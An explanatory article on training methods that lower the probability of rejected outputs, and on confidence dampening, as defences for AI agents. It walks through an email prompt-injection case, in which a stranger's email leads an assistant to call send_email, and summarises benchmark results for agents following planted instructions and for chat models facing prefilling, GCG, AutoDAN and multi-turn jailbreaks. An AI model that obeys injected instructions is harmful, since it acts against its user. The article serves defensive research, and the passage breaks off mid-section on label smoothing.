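# Penalised training on rejected outputs and confidence dampening to reduce unsafe behaviour in AI agents

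## What does it mean to train an agent on outputs it should not produce?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act, for example by sending email, running code or editing files, usually over several steps. Developers train such models mostly to imitate examples of good behaviour. Penalised training adds examples of bad behaviour. Each contains a rejected output, meaning a response or tool call that the model should not produce in that situation, and training lowers the probability of that output. A looser group of methods adjusts the model's confidence instead, so that it commits less firmly to any one output or acts less readily when it is unsure. Both approaches attract interest because an agent's mistakes are actions, and some, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

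### One email, two continuations

For example, a user might ask an assistant that manages their mailbox to summarise the two most recent emails. The second email is from a stranger and asks the assistant to send a short message to an outside address. The assistant can either write the summary, treating the request as part of the email's content, or follow the request by calling its `send_email` tool.

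Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, turned this situation into a public contest, in which 839 participants wrote 208,095 distinct attack prompts. One successful entry looks like a hurried note from a colleague. The attack is an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in data the agent reads so that the agent does something its user did not ask for. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and listed assistants that read and send email among the likely targets. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. The user's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one stretch of text. Developers can put markers between the parts, but an attacker can imitate them in the email. The attack also works outside contests, and Microsoft issued a vulnerability notice, CVE-2025-32711,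 for an email-based injection.

What could training change here? A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. It may always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The probability of a whole output $y$, given the preceding text $x$, is the product over its tokens:

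$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.04, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

A tool call is also a string of tokens. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses a format for most of its experiments in which the model writes an opening marker, the tool's name and arguments, and a closing marker. A program outside the model then reads that block and executes it. Whether the assistant writes a summary or calls a tool therefore depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. Suppose that at the start of its turn the model assigns 0.3 to the token that opens a tool call and 0.7 to the first token of a summary. With sampling, about three runs in ten would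 begin a call. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so no run would begin a call unless a better-worded email raised the probability of the tool-call token above that of the summary token.

### Attack success and useful work

Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is how well the agent completes its user's legitimate tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment with 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases, measures utility in two ways. Benign utility is the fraction of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the fraction of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects.

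Attack success and task completion are separate outcomes. The mailbox assistant can send the attacker's message and then deliver a good summary, a possibility that *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) notes for AgentDojo's tasks. It can also ignore the planted request and still write a poor summary.

Attack success and utility need to be considered together. An agent that never acts has an attack success rate of zero, but it also completes no tasks. Real defences can also reduce attack success while making the agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a test of PIGuard, a detector for injected instructions, on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. With no defence, a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. PIGuard reduced that to 0.0%, but utility without any attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the benchmark generated new attacks against the defended agent, they succeeded 8.2% of the time, more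 often than the fixed attacks had against the undefended agent.

Incompetence also lowers the attack success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest this is because weak models often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, measured separately how often agents began to follow a planted instruction and how often they achieved the attacker's goal. OpenAI's o1 began to follow the instruction in 85.7% of cases but achieved the goal in only 16.7%. For an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the figures were 51.2% and 2.4%. The conference version of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence", and it is not a reliable protection as agents improve.

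Scoring rules also affect how secure an agent appears. *Heads of Security* (2026) stops any AgentDojo run that exceeds 12,288 tokens and counts both the user's task and the attacker's as failed. A defence that made the agent ramble past this limit would therefore appear more secure, and only the utility score would show the problem. The paper also uses an email-assistant benchmark whose built-in scoring measures only attack success.

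Tests differ in what they count as a successful attack. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which presents a defence that trains on rejected outputs, mostly counts an attack as successful if the model's response begins with the word "Hacked". Abdelnabi and colleagues require the attack to get past any filter in place and produce the right tool call with the right arguments. A 5% success rate on one of these tests is therefore of little use for predicting the rate on the other.

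### Changing the weights

A model's probabilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during its original training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a situation with a good output, and every update makes the tokens of that output more probable. For the mailbox assistant, an example would be the injected email paired with a proper summary.

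Chen and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap. When a classifier with two labels becomes more confident in one, it becomes less confident in the other. But a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and outputs of length $L$ has $V^L$ possible outputs, so a good summary may gain probability from almost any of the others, and the harmful tool call may keep most of its own. They therefore add a rejected output to each training example, alongside the situation and the preferred output. Here the rejected output is the call to `send_email`, and the objective increases the difference between its probability and that of the preferred output. The argument is plausible, but it does not settle how much the rejected outputs add in practice. Kovalenko and Redchych, working with small models and a different kind of mistake, found that they added nothing over further training on good examples.

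Agents can make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. In one kind of training pair, both examples share the same conversation up to the user's request to cancel a meeting. In the preferred turn, the agent proposes the cancellation and waits for the user to confirm, while in the rejected turn it cancels straight away.

Updating every weight takes a lot of computing power, so both teams train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. The original weights stay frozen, so removing the adapter restores the original model. For a large weight matrix, training learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it as a correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-16 adapter for it needs 131,072, or less than 1% of that. Chen and colleagues trained under 0.5% of the weights in all their experiments. Kovalenko and Redchych trained 26 million parameters on top of a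 model with about four billion.

Some objectives also compare the model in training with a reference model, which is a frozen copy made before the penalised stage of training. If the reference gives the harmful call a probability of 0.3 and the model in training gives it 0.03, the objective uses the ratio 0.03/0.3 = 0.1 instead of the raw probability. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the reference stays fixed while training updates the other model. The comparison discourages the new model from moving far from the old one while it learns to avoid the rejected outputs. Holding two models almost doubles the memory that training needs, but adapters reduce the extra memory. Kovalenko and Redchych, for example, keep one frozen base model and attach the reference to it as a second, frozen adapter.

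### Two families

Penalised training targets specific outputs that a person or program has marked as wrong. In this situation, the marked output is the call to `send_email`, and training pushes its probability from 0.3 towards zero. Ideally the summary gains the probability that the call loses, but a penalty alone does not ensure this.

Methods that lower confidence have no such target, or a much vaguer one. They come in two versions. The first makes the whole distribution less concentrated. The usual measure is entropy, which is low when one option takes nearly all the probability and high when many options share it. Using natural logarithms, a split of 0.99 to 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.06, and a split of 0.6 to 0.4 has about 0.67. Training for higher entropy moves the model from the first split towards the second, whichever option is dangerous. If the summary started with the 0.99,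 this training raises the probability of the harmful call from 0.01 towards 0.4.

The second version changes how the model decides whether to act. The model learns to ask its user, decline or stop when it is unsure, and to go ahead otherwise. The mailbox assistant might tell its user that one of the emails contains a request to message an unknown address, and ask whether to send the message. This is closer to what people mean by caution in a person. It also overlaps with the other family, because a developer can teach an agent to ask first by marking the unconfirmed call as a rejected output, as in the cancelled meeting above.

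"Confidence dampening" has no settled technical meaning. Researchers write about confidence penalties, entropy regularisation and calibration, which are related but not interchangeable. The evidence that any of these makes agents safer is much weaker than the evidence on training with rejected outputs.

Both families change the model's weights, whereas input filters and permission systems do not. A filter scans the email for signs of an attack before or while the model processes it. In the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, text classifiers caught only 60–68% of the attacks, because many of them looked like ordinary business mail. A permission system checks each tool call before it runs. Progent, for example, has a policy language that grants every call the least privilege it needs. The model still puts the same probability on the harmful call, but an outside rule blocks it, however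 the attack is worded. But a rule that forbids email to unknown addresses also blocks emails the user wants to send. Training offers no guarantee, but it can in principle teach the model to distinguish those emails from the ones an attacker requests.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish detection from prevention. A detector that spots the attack and refuses to continue protects the user but doesn't give them the summary they asked for. Chen and colleagues pursue the harder goal of getting the model to answer the user's request as well as it would have without the attack.

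### Where the objectives came from

The main training objectives were all first developed for purposes other than agent safety. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, penalised low-entropy outputs to reduce overfitting, and tested the penalty on image classification, language modelling, translation and speech recognition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to make generated text less repetitive. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the short word sequences in their baseline model's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text, and unlikelihood training directly lowered the probability of the repeated tokens. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without reinforcement learning,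 widening the gap in probability between the two relative to a reference model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, introduced NPO, which uses only the worse responses, to make a model forget private or copyrighted text. They met a form of the inert agent problem, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has forgotten the text but is useless. Chen and colleagues applied DPO to prompt injection, and Kovalenko and Redchych applied unlikelihood training and NPO to individual tool calls.

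## How does training push down the probability of a rejected output?

A model's token probabilities come from scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Training changes the model's weights, and so its logits, to reduce a number called the loss. Gradient descent computes how the loss varies with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The main ways of penalising a rejected output use different losses, which can be compared by how strongly each pushes on the rejected token's logit. The derivations below all use the fact that, under the softmax, raising token $i$'s own logit raises $\log p_i$ at the rate $1-p_i$, while raising the logit of another token $k$ lowers $\log p_i$ at the rate $p_k$.

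### Four losses

Ordinary training on a good token minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The crudest penalty flips the sign and minimises $\log p$ for a rejected token. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it increases the ordinary loss. The downward push on the rejected token's logit is $1-p$, so it gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, rising from 0.7 at $p=0.3$ to 0.99 at $p=0.01$. The loss also has no lower bound, since $\log p$ goes to minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero, so the weights keep moving long after the output has become very unlikely.

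Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget the biographies of some of 200 fictitious authors. When the task was to forget 1% of them, gradient ascent reached its best forgetting score at the sixth update and then got drastically worse. Models trained this way also tended to produce repeated words or gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the best stopping point varied from case to case, and the team found no pattern in it.

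Unlikelihood training minimises $-\log(1-p)$ instead. The slope of this loss with respect to $p$ is $1/(1-p)$, and the slope of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. Their product, $p$, is the size of the push on the logit. The push is 0.3 at the start of the example and 0.01 once the token has become rare, so training stabilises on its own. But an output that is already uncommon gets hardly any push, and an agent that emails a stranger in one run out of a hundred is still a problem.

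Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses the ratio $r$ of the rejected output's current probability to its probability under the frozen reference model. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

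At the start $r=1$ and $W=1$, so the first update is the same as in gradient ascent. As $r$ falls, $W$ falls towards zero at a rate that depends on $\beta$. In the limit of $\beta$ going to zero, $W$ stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, $W$ drops to one half only when the rejected output is about 59,000 times less likely than under the reference. Because $r$ covers the whole output, thirty tokens that are each 31% less likely are enough to reach this point.

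The table gives the downward push on a single rejected token, computed from these formulas for a reference probability of 0.3.

| Current probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO, $\beta=1$ | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

Zhang and colleagues also proved that NPO moves the weights more slowly than gradient ascent in logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Under gradient ascent, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates, while under NPO it grows only with the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that made the model forget 10% of the authors to a meaningful degree while keeping most of its general ability.

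Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a preferred output $y^+$ as well as a rejected output $y^-$ for the same situation $x$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The margin $m$ is zero at the start. Each update pushes $\log \pi_\theta(y^+|x)$ up and $\log \pi_\theta(y^-|x)$ down with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the margin grows. (Zhang and colleagues divide the loss by $\beta$. This rescales the numbers without changing the direction of any update.) Deleting the preferred output from this loss is how they arrived at NPO.

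### What to keep and which tokens to suppress

NPO leaves open what the model should answer in place of the rejected output, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out, and the same goes for gradient ascent and for unlikelihood on its own. Developers therefore add a retain term, which is the ordinary loss $-\log p$ on good examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$$

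When the good examples come from unrelated tasks, the term protects general ability. When they are the preferred outputs for the situations where the penalty applies, it also teaches the model what to do instead. Kovalenko and Redchych use both kinds. They pair every penalised example with the good action from the same point in the conversation, with $\lambda = 0.3$, and half of all training batches contain only good examples.

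Zhang and colleagues found that raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 helped the model keep more of its usefulness and also forget better. They suspect that the term preserves sentence patterns, so the penalty removes particular facts without damaging fluency. Raising the weight further to 5 made the forgetting worse, possibly because the term outweighed the penalty.

The penalty also needs to apply to the tokens that make the output wrong. Suppose the user asks the mailbox assistant to email a colleague, and the rejected output is a `send_email` call with an attacker's address in place of the colleague's. The good call and the bad one have the same opening marker, tool name and closing marker, and only the address is wrong. A penalty on the whole call would also lower the probability of calling `send_email` at all, and of finishing a call properly.

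Kovalenko and Redchych suppress the span that begins at the first token where the bad turn differs from the good one and ends before the longest run of closing tokens that the two turns share. The exception is a bad turn that stops before a call it should have made. The mistake there is the end-of-turn token, so they suppress only that token.

The team learned the value of this from a failed first round, in which the span ran to the end of the turn. The models trained with NPO and DPO left 29–68% of their tool-call blocks unclosed, and NPO produced repeated tokens in 48% of the tasks in a harder test set. Two further mistakes contributed. One was that the team applied $\beta=0.1$ to the average log-probability per token instead of the sum over the span, as the formula requires. NPO's push should halve once the log-probability of the whole span has fallen by 11 nats (units of natural logarithm),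 but with the average it halves only after a fall of 11 nats per token. Training drove the bad spans about 30 nats per token below the reference.

The remaining mistake was using the original model as the reference, although training continued from a model that supervised fine-tuning had already improved. That model already gave the bad spans about 7 nats per token less log-probability than the original did. On a span of 20 tokens the difference is 140 nats, so a correctly scaled NPO loss would have had a weight $W$ of about two millionths before training began. The team didn't see any of this until they ran the models on new tasks, because the penalty loss went to zero during training as intended.

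### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the rejected output loses, other outputs gain. Suppose the mailbox assistant has just read the injected email and has four possible next actions:

| Next action | Before | A removed, rest rescaled | A trained down to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe A: send the message the attacker asked for | 0.60 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Unsafe B: forward the whole inbox to the attacker | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.92 |
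| Write the summary the user wanted | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ask the user what to do | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.02 |

The middle column is an idealised calculation in which A disappears and the other three actions keep their proportions. Removing A completely only lowers the probability of an unsafe action from 0.85 to $0.25/0.40 = 0.625$. The assistant is still more likely than not to do something unsafe, and under greedy decoding it always will.

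Gradient descent changes the proportions, however. For a single token, gradient ascent, unlikelihood and NPO all move the logits in the same direction and differ only in speed. They lower the rejected token's logit and raise every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. B's logit therefore rises two and a half times as much as the summary's, and B becomes more likely relative to the summary with every update.

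The last column shows the result of this process in small steps, assuming that training can move each action's logit freely. The exact solution is that the quantities $e^{-z_j}$ for the three surviving actions start in the ratio 4 : 10 : 20 and all decrease by the same amount. When A reaches 0.01, they are about 0.37, 6.37 and 16.37, and the actions' shares are proportional to their reciprocals. The total probability of an unsafe action is now 0.93, higher than before training, although the penalty loss fell throughout. This calculation is also idealised, because real logits depend on shared weights and do not move freely.

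Researchers have seen the same pattern in real models, mostly while studying DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls it the squeezing effect. As DPO training went on, probability concentrated on the model's single most likely sequence, while the probability of all other responses, including the preferred ones, kept falling. The effect was stronger when the penalty fell on outputs that were already unlikely under the model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, likewise traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected outputs whose loss is already small but which still contribute an outsized share of the gradient.

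Adding a preferred output to the training can lower the probability of other tokens instead of raising it. Welleck and colleagues derived the combined gradient for a likelihood term on the preferred token and an unlikelihood term, with weight $\alpha$, on the rejected one. The likelihood term lowers the probability of every token except the preferred one, and the unlikelihood term raises the probability of every token except the rejected one. For a token that is neither, such as B, the two effects cancel when the rejected token's probability is $1/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1$, that point is 0.5. The rejected token A starts at 0.60, so training raises B's probability at first and lowers it once A drops below 0.5. With $\alpha=0.3$, the effects cancel at 0.77, so B's probability falls from the start.

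If the logits can again move freely, DPO on the pair of the summary and A moves only those two of the four logits, because the contributions of the other two cancel in the difference between the log-probabilities. Raising the summary's logit by 4 and lowering A's by 4 gives the summary a probability of 0.95, B 0.04 and A 0.002. On paper, DPO therefore solves the problem of B, the second bad action, even though B is not in the pair.

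### When the preferred output becomes less likely too

In practice the preferred output often loses probability under DPO. The loss depends only on the margin, and many different outcomes produce the same margin. Take $\beta=0.1$ and suppose that the reference model gives both outputs a log-probability of $-10$. At the start the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. After some training the preferred output has fallen to $-12$ and the rejected one to $-20$:

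$$m = 0.1\,[(-12+10)-(-20+10)] = 0.1\,(-2+10) = 0.8, \qquad -\log\sigma(0.8) = 0.371$$

The loss has nearly halved, but the preferred output is now $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, times as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the preferred output had stayed at $-10$ and the rejected one had fallen to $-18$, so a developer who watches only the loss can't tell the two cases apart.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces the loss but leaves the average log-probability of the preferred outputs lower than it was at the start. They call it benign if the probability moves to outputs that are about as good, such as a different wording of the same answer, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

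In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with a single token whether it agreed. After briefly fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers, they trained it with DPO on one prompt, with one preferred and one rejected token, and repeated this for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never". The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting they report.

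The four-action calculation says that this should be impossible, since DPO on freely moving logits always raises the preferred token. The difference lies in the shared weights. A model computes each logit as the inner product of a hidden vector $h$, which summarises the text so far, and a vector $W_k$ that belongs to token $k$. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, and this changes every token's logit by an amount proportional to

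$$\langle W_k,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

A one-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can become more probable when training prefers "No" to "Never". The token vectors are $-2$ for "Never", $-1$ for "No" and $+1$ for "Yes". The direction from "Never" to "No" is $+1$, which is also the direction towards "Yes". A small step of size $\epsilon$ in that direction changes the logit of "Never" by $-2\epsilon$, "No" by $-\epsilon$ and "Yes" by $+\epsilon$. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both. Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which favours the preferred token, so displacement occurs only when the effect of the step is larger. Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred token's probability falls more steeply the more its vector points in the same direction as the rejected token's.

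For longer outputs they derived a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two outputs are, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_{k'}$ are the hidden vectors from which the model computes each token of the preferred and the rejected output. The researchers tested the score by using it to rank the pairs in a standard preference dataset, then training models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred outputs lost more probability when the pairs had higher scores, and gained probability when the pairs had the lowest scores. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the losses.

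Other explanations may also hold. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that a fall is inevitable when the preferred outputs resemble samples from the reference model. Their average log-ratio is then the negative of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never below zero. But Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning on preferred answers, so this argument can't fully explain the fall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a few outlier tokens with sharply falling probabilities accounted for a significant part of the loss.

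By Razin and colleagues' definition, a fall in the preferred output's probability during training counts as displacement only if it takes the probability below its starting value. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, reports that under DPO the preferred output's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined to about $+2$, while the rejected output's fell to about $-25$. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio to the reference, so $+2$ means the preferred output was still more likely than at the start, and its decline was a warning sign but not yet displacement.

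### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement can defeat the purpose of safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, they sampled two responses from each model. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a separate reward model to break ties. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

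The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out test prompts. The training had no other goal, such as keeping the models helpful, that could explain the drops.

The refusal rate dropped because of the pairs used in training. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, one of them marked as rejected. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of similar refusals, just as lowering "Never" had lowered "No", and compliant answers became more likely. Training separately on pairs of two non-refusals had the same effect. When the researchers instead used human-labelled pairs of responses from a varied set of models, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop.

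The researchers don't claim that this happens everywhere, and they note that DPO has improved many models. Its side effects are often harmless in open-ended conversation, where many answers are acceptable, but the risk is greater where few outputs are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Like mathematics problems, tool calls have few right outputs, since one wrong argument can make a call useless or harmful.

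None of these experiments involved an agent, so applying their results to tool use is an inference. A summary and a call to `send_email` are very different texts, so training on that pair is probably fairly safe by the CHES measure. Two calls to the same tool that differ only in the address are much more similar, like "No" and "Never", so training on them is probably riskier. Unfortunately, the model also learns the most precise lessons from such similar pairs.

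### Separating refusal from suppression

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) traces DPO's weakness in safety training to its gradient and makes two criticisms. The first is that DPO stops teaching the safe response too early. DPO pushes the safe (preferred) response up and the harmful (rejected) one down with equal strength, and both pushes weaken as the gap between the responses widens. Once the gap in logits has grown by $C$, each push has shrunk to roughly $e^{-\beta C}$ of its full strength, or 0.7% for $\beta=0.5$ and $C=10$. The gap can grow this much because the harmful response has become very unlikely, even if the safe one is no more likely than before. Weakening the push on the harmful response is desirable because it prevents collapse, but there is no reason to weaken the push on the safe response as well.

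They also criticise DPO for putting no explicit limit on responses that appear in no preference pair. An update can accidentally raise the logits of these responses, which lowers the probability of the safe one. Their measurements are consistent with this. After a harmful opening, their DPO-trained model gave the tokens of the safe response an even lower probability than the original model did.

Their remedy, DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal), gives each output its own loss. The safe response gets an ordinary likelihood term and the harmful response gets NPO:

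$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^s \mid x \oplus y^h_{<k}) + \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^\beta\right)$$

Here $y^s$ is the safe response, $y^h$ is the harmful one, and $r$ is the ratio of the harmful response's probability to its probability under the reference model. $x \oplus y^h_{<k}$ means that the prompt already contains the first few tokens of the harmful response. This trains the model to break off and refuse after starting a harmful response. A retain term on harmless instructions makes up 80% of the total loss.

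The remedy's gradient diverges from DPO's over the course of training. For a single token and without the harmful opening, the update raises the safe logit with weight 1, lowers the harmful logit with weight $W$, and lowers all logits, in proportion to their probabilities, with weight $1-W$. (The paper's formula omits the constant 2 in $W$.) At the first update, $W=1$ and the update has the same direction as DPO's. As the harmful response becomes less likely, $W$ goes to zero and the update becomes plain supervised fine-tuning on the safe response, which continues with weight 1 and also lowers the probability of all other responses.

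A variant called W-DOOR gives more weight to the tokens that turn a response into a refusal, such as "cannot". It identifies them by finding tokens to which a safety-trained model assigns a higher probability than the reference model does.

The team tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B against several jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a chat model to answer a harmful request. A prefilling attack starts the model's answer with a few compliant words. GCG and AutoDAN automatically search for text that makes the model comply when added to the request. A multi-turn attack leads up to the request over several messages. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B in percent, with attack success in the first four columns. XSTest measures how often the model refuses harmless questions, and HellaSwag tests common-sense text completion.

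| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | Refusals on XSTest | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 40.9 | 57.7 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 | 56.4 |
| SFT after harmful openings | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 57.3 |
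| Representation rerouting | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 40.4 | 57.4 |

DOOR clearly improves on DPO, but training on rejected examples accounts for only part of the improvement. Against prefilling, supervised fine-tuning on refusals after a harmful opening cut attack success from 54.7% to 7.1%, and adding NPO cut it by another 1.6 points. On Gemma-2-2B, adding NPO cut it from 1.0% to 0.9%. NPO helped more against the automated searches, lowering attack success by about 4 to 5 points for GCG on each model and for AutoDAN on Llama. Multi-turn attacks on Llama remained nearly as successful as before under all of these losses. Representation rerouting, which alters the model's internal representations of harmful content, did far better against those multi-turn attacks and both automated searches, but was much weaker against prefilling.

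All of these tests used chat models, which should refuse harmful requests. An agent that encounters an injected instruction still has to finish its user's task.

### Adding likelihood back

DOOR contains the usual repair for displacement, which is a likelihood term on the preferred output. In most other work researchers keep DPO and add the term to it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

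In the numerical example, DPO alone gave a loss of 0.371 whether the preferred output's log-probability had fallen to $-12$ or stayed at $-10$. The likelihood term adds $12\lambda$ to the loss in the first case and $10\lambda$ in the second, so the loss is now lower when the log-probability stays at $-10$. Even a small $\lambda$ matters. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's push on the preferred output's log-probability starts at 0.05 and has dropped to 0.03 by the time the loss reaches 0.371. A likelihood term with $\lambda=0.05$ doubles the push at the start and does not weaken as the margin widens. A large $\lambda$ turns the procedure into supervised fine-tuning with a minor penalty attached.

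Several other variants also aim to keep the probability of the preferred output stable. *ACPO* constrains the two sides of the DPO loss unequally, so that training mainly lowers the probability of the rejected output and leaves that of the preferred output roughly unchanged. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a regularisation term that acts on outlier tokens. With this term, the likelihood of the preferred responses stayed similar throughout DPO training.

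In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding the likelihood term when training on the full dataset prevented the drop in refusal rates. Refusal rates rose more when they used unmodified DPO and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusals began to fall again.

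## How can an agent's confidence be lowered, and does that make it safer?

Researchers lower a model's confidence in three ways. They flatten its output distribution so that no single option has nearly all the probability, penalise confident mistakes more heavily in training, or teach an agent to ask its user or stop when it is unsure. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with a confidence or entropy penalty and then measured its unsafe actions or its resistance to injected instructions. The nearest evidence comes from work on mathematics, question answering, prompted agents and chat models, and some of it suggests that lowering confidence in the wrong place makes a model less safe.

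### Flattening the output distribution

The confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues subtracts the entropy $H$ of the output distribution from the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A model can now reduce its loss by spreading probability over more options. Raising option $i$'s logit changes the entropy at the rate

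$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(-\log p_i - H)$$

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.97 to a safe action and 0.01 to each of three unsafe ones, so the entropy is about 0.17. With $\beta=1$, the entropy term pushes the safe action's logit down by 0.133 and each unsafe action's logit up by 0.044. The formula depends only on the probabilities, so the pushes would be the same if the 0.97 belonged to an unsafe action.

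Pereyra and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 on one set of images to 2.5 for translation. They also describe a version of the penalty that applies only when the entropy $H$ is below a threshold $\Gamma$, which adds $\beta\max(0,\Gamma-H)$ to the loss. (The paper prints a minus sign before this term, which would reward the low entropy it is meant to penalise.) The gains were useful but modest. For example, the penalty lowered the error rate on one speech-recognition test from 23.2% to 22.0%.

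Label smoothing changes the training target instead. Ordinary fine-tuning treats the good token as if its probability should be 1. Label smoothing takes away a small share $\epsilon$ and spreads it evenly over all $V$ options:

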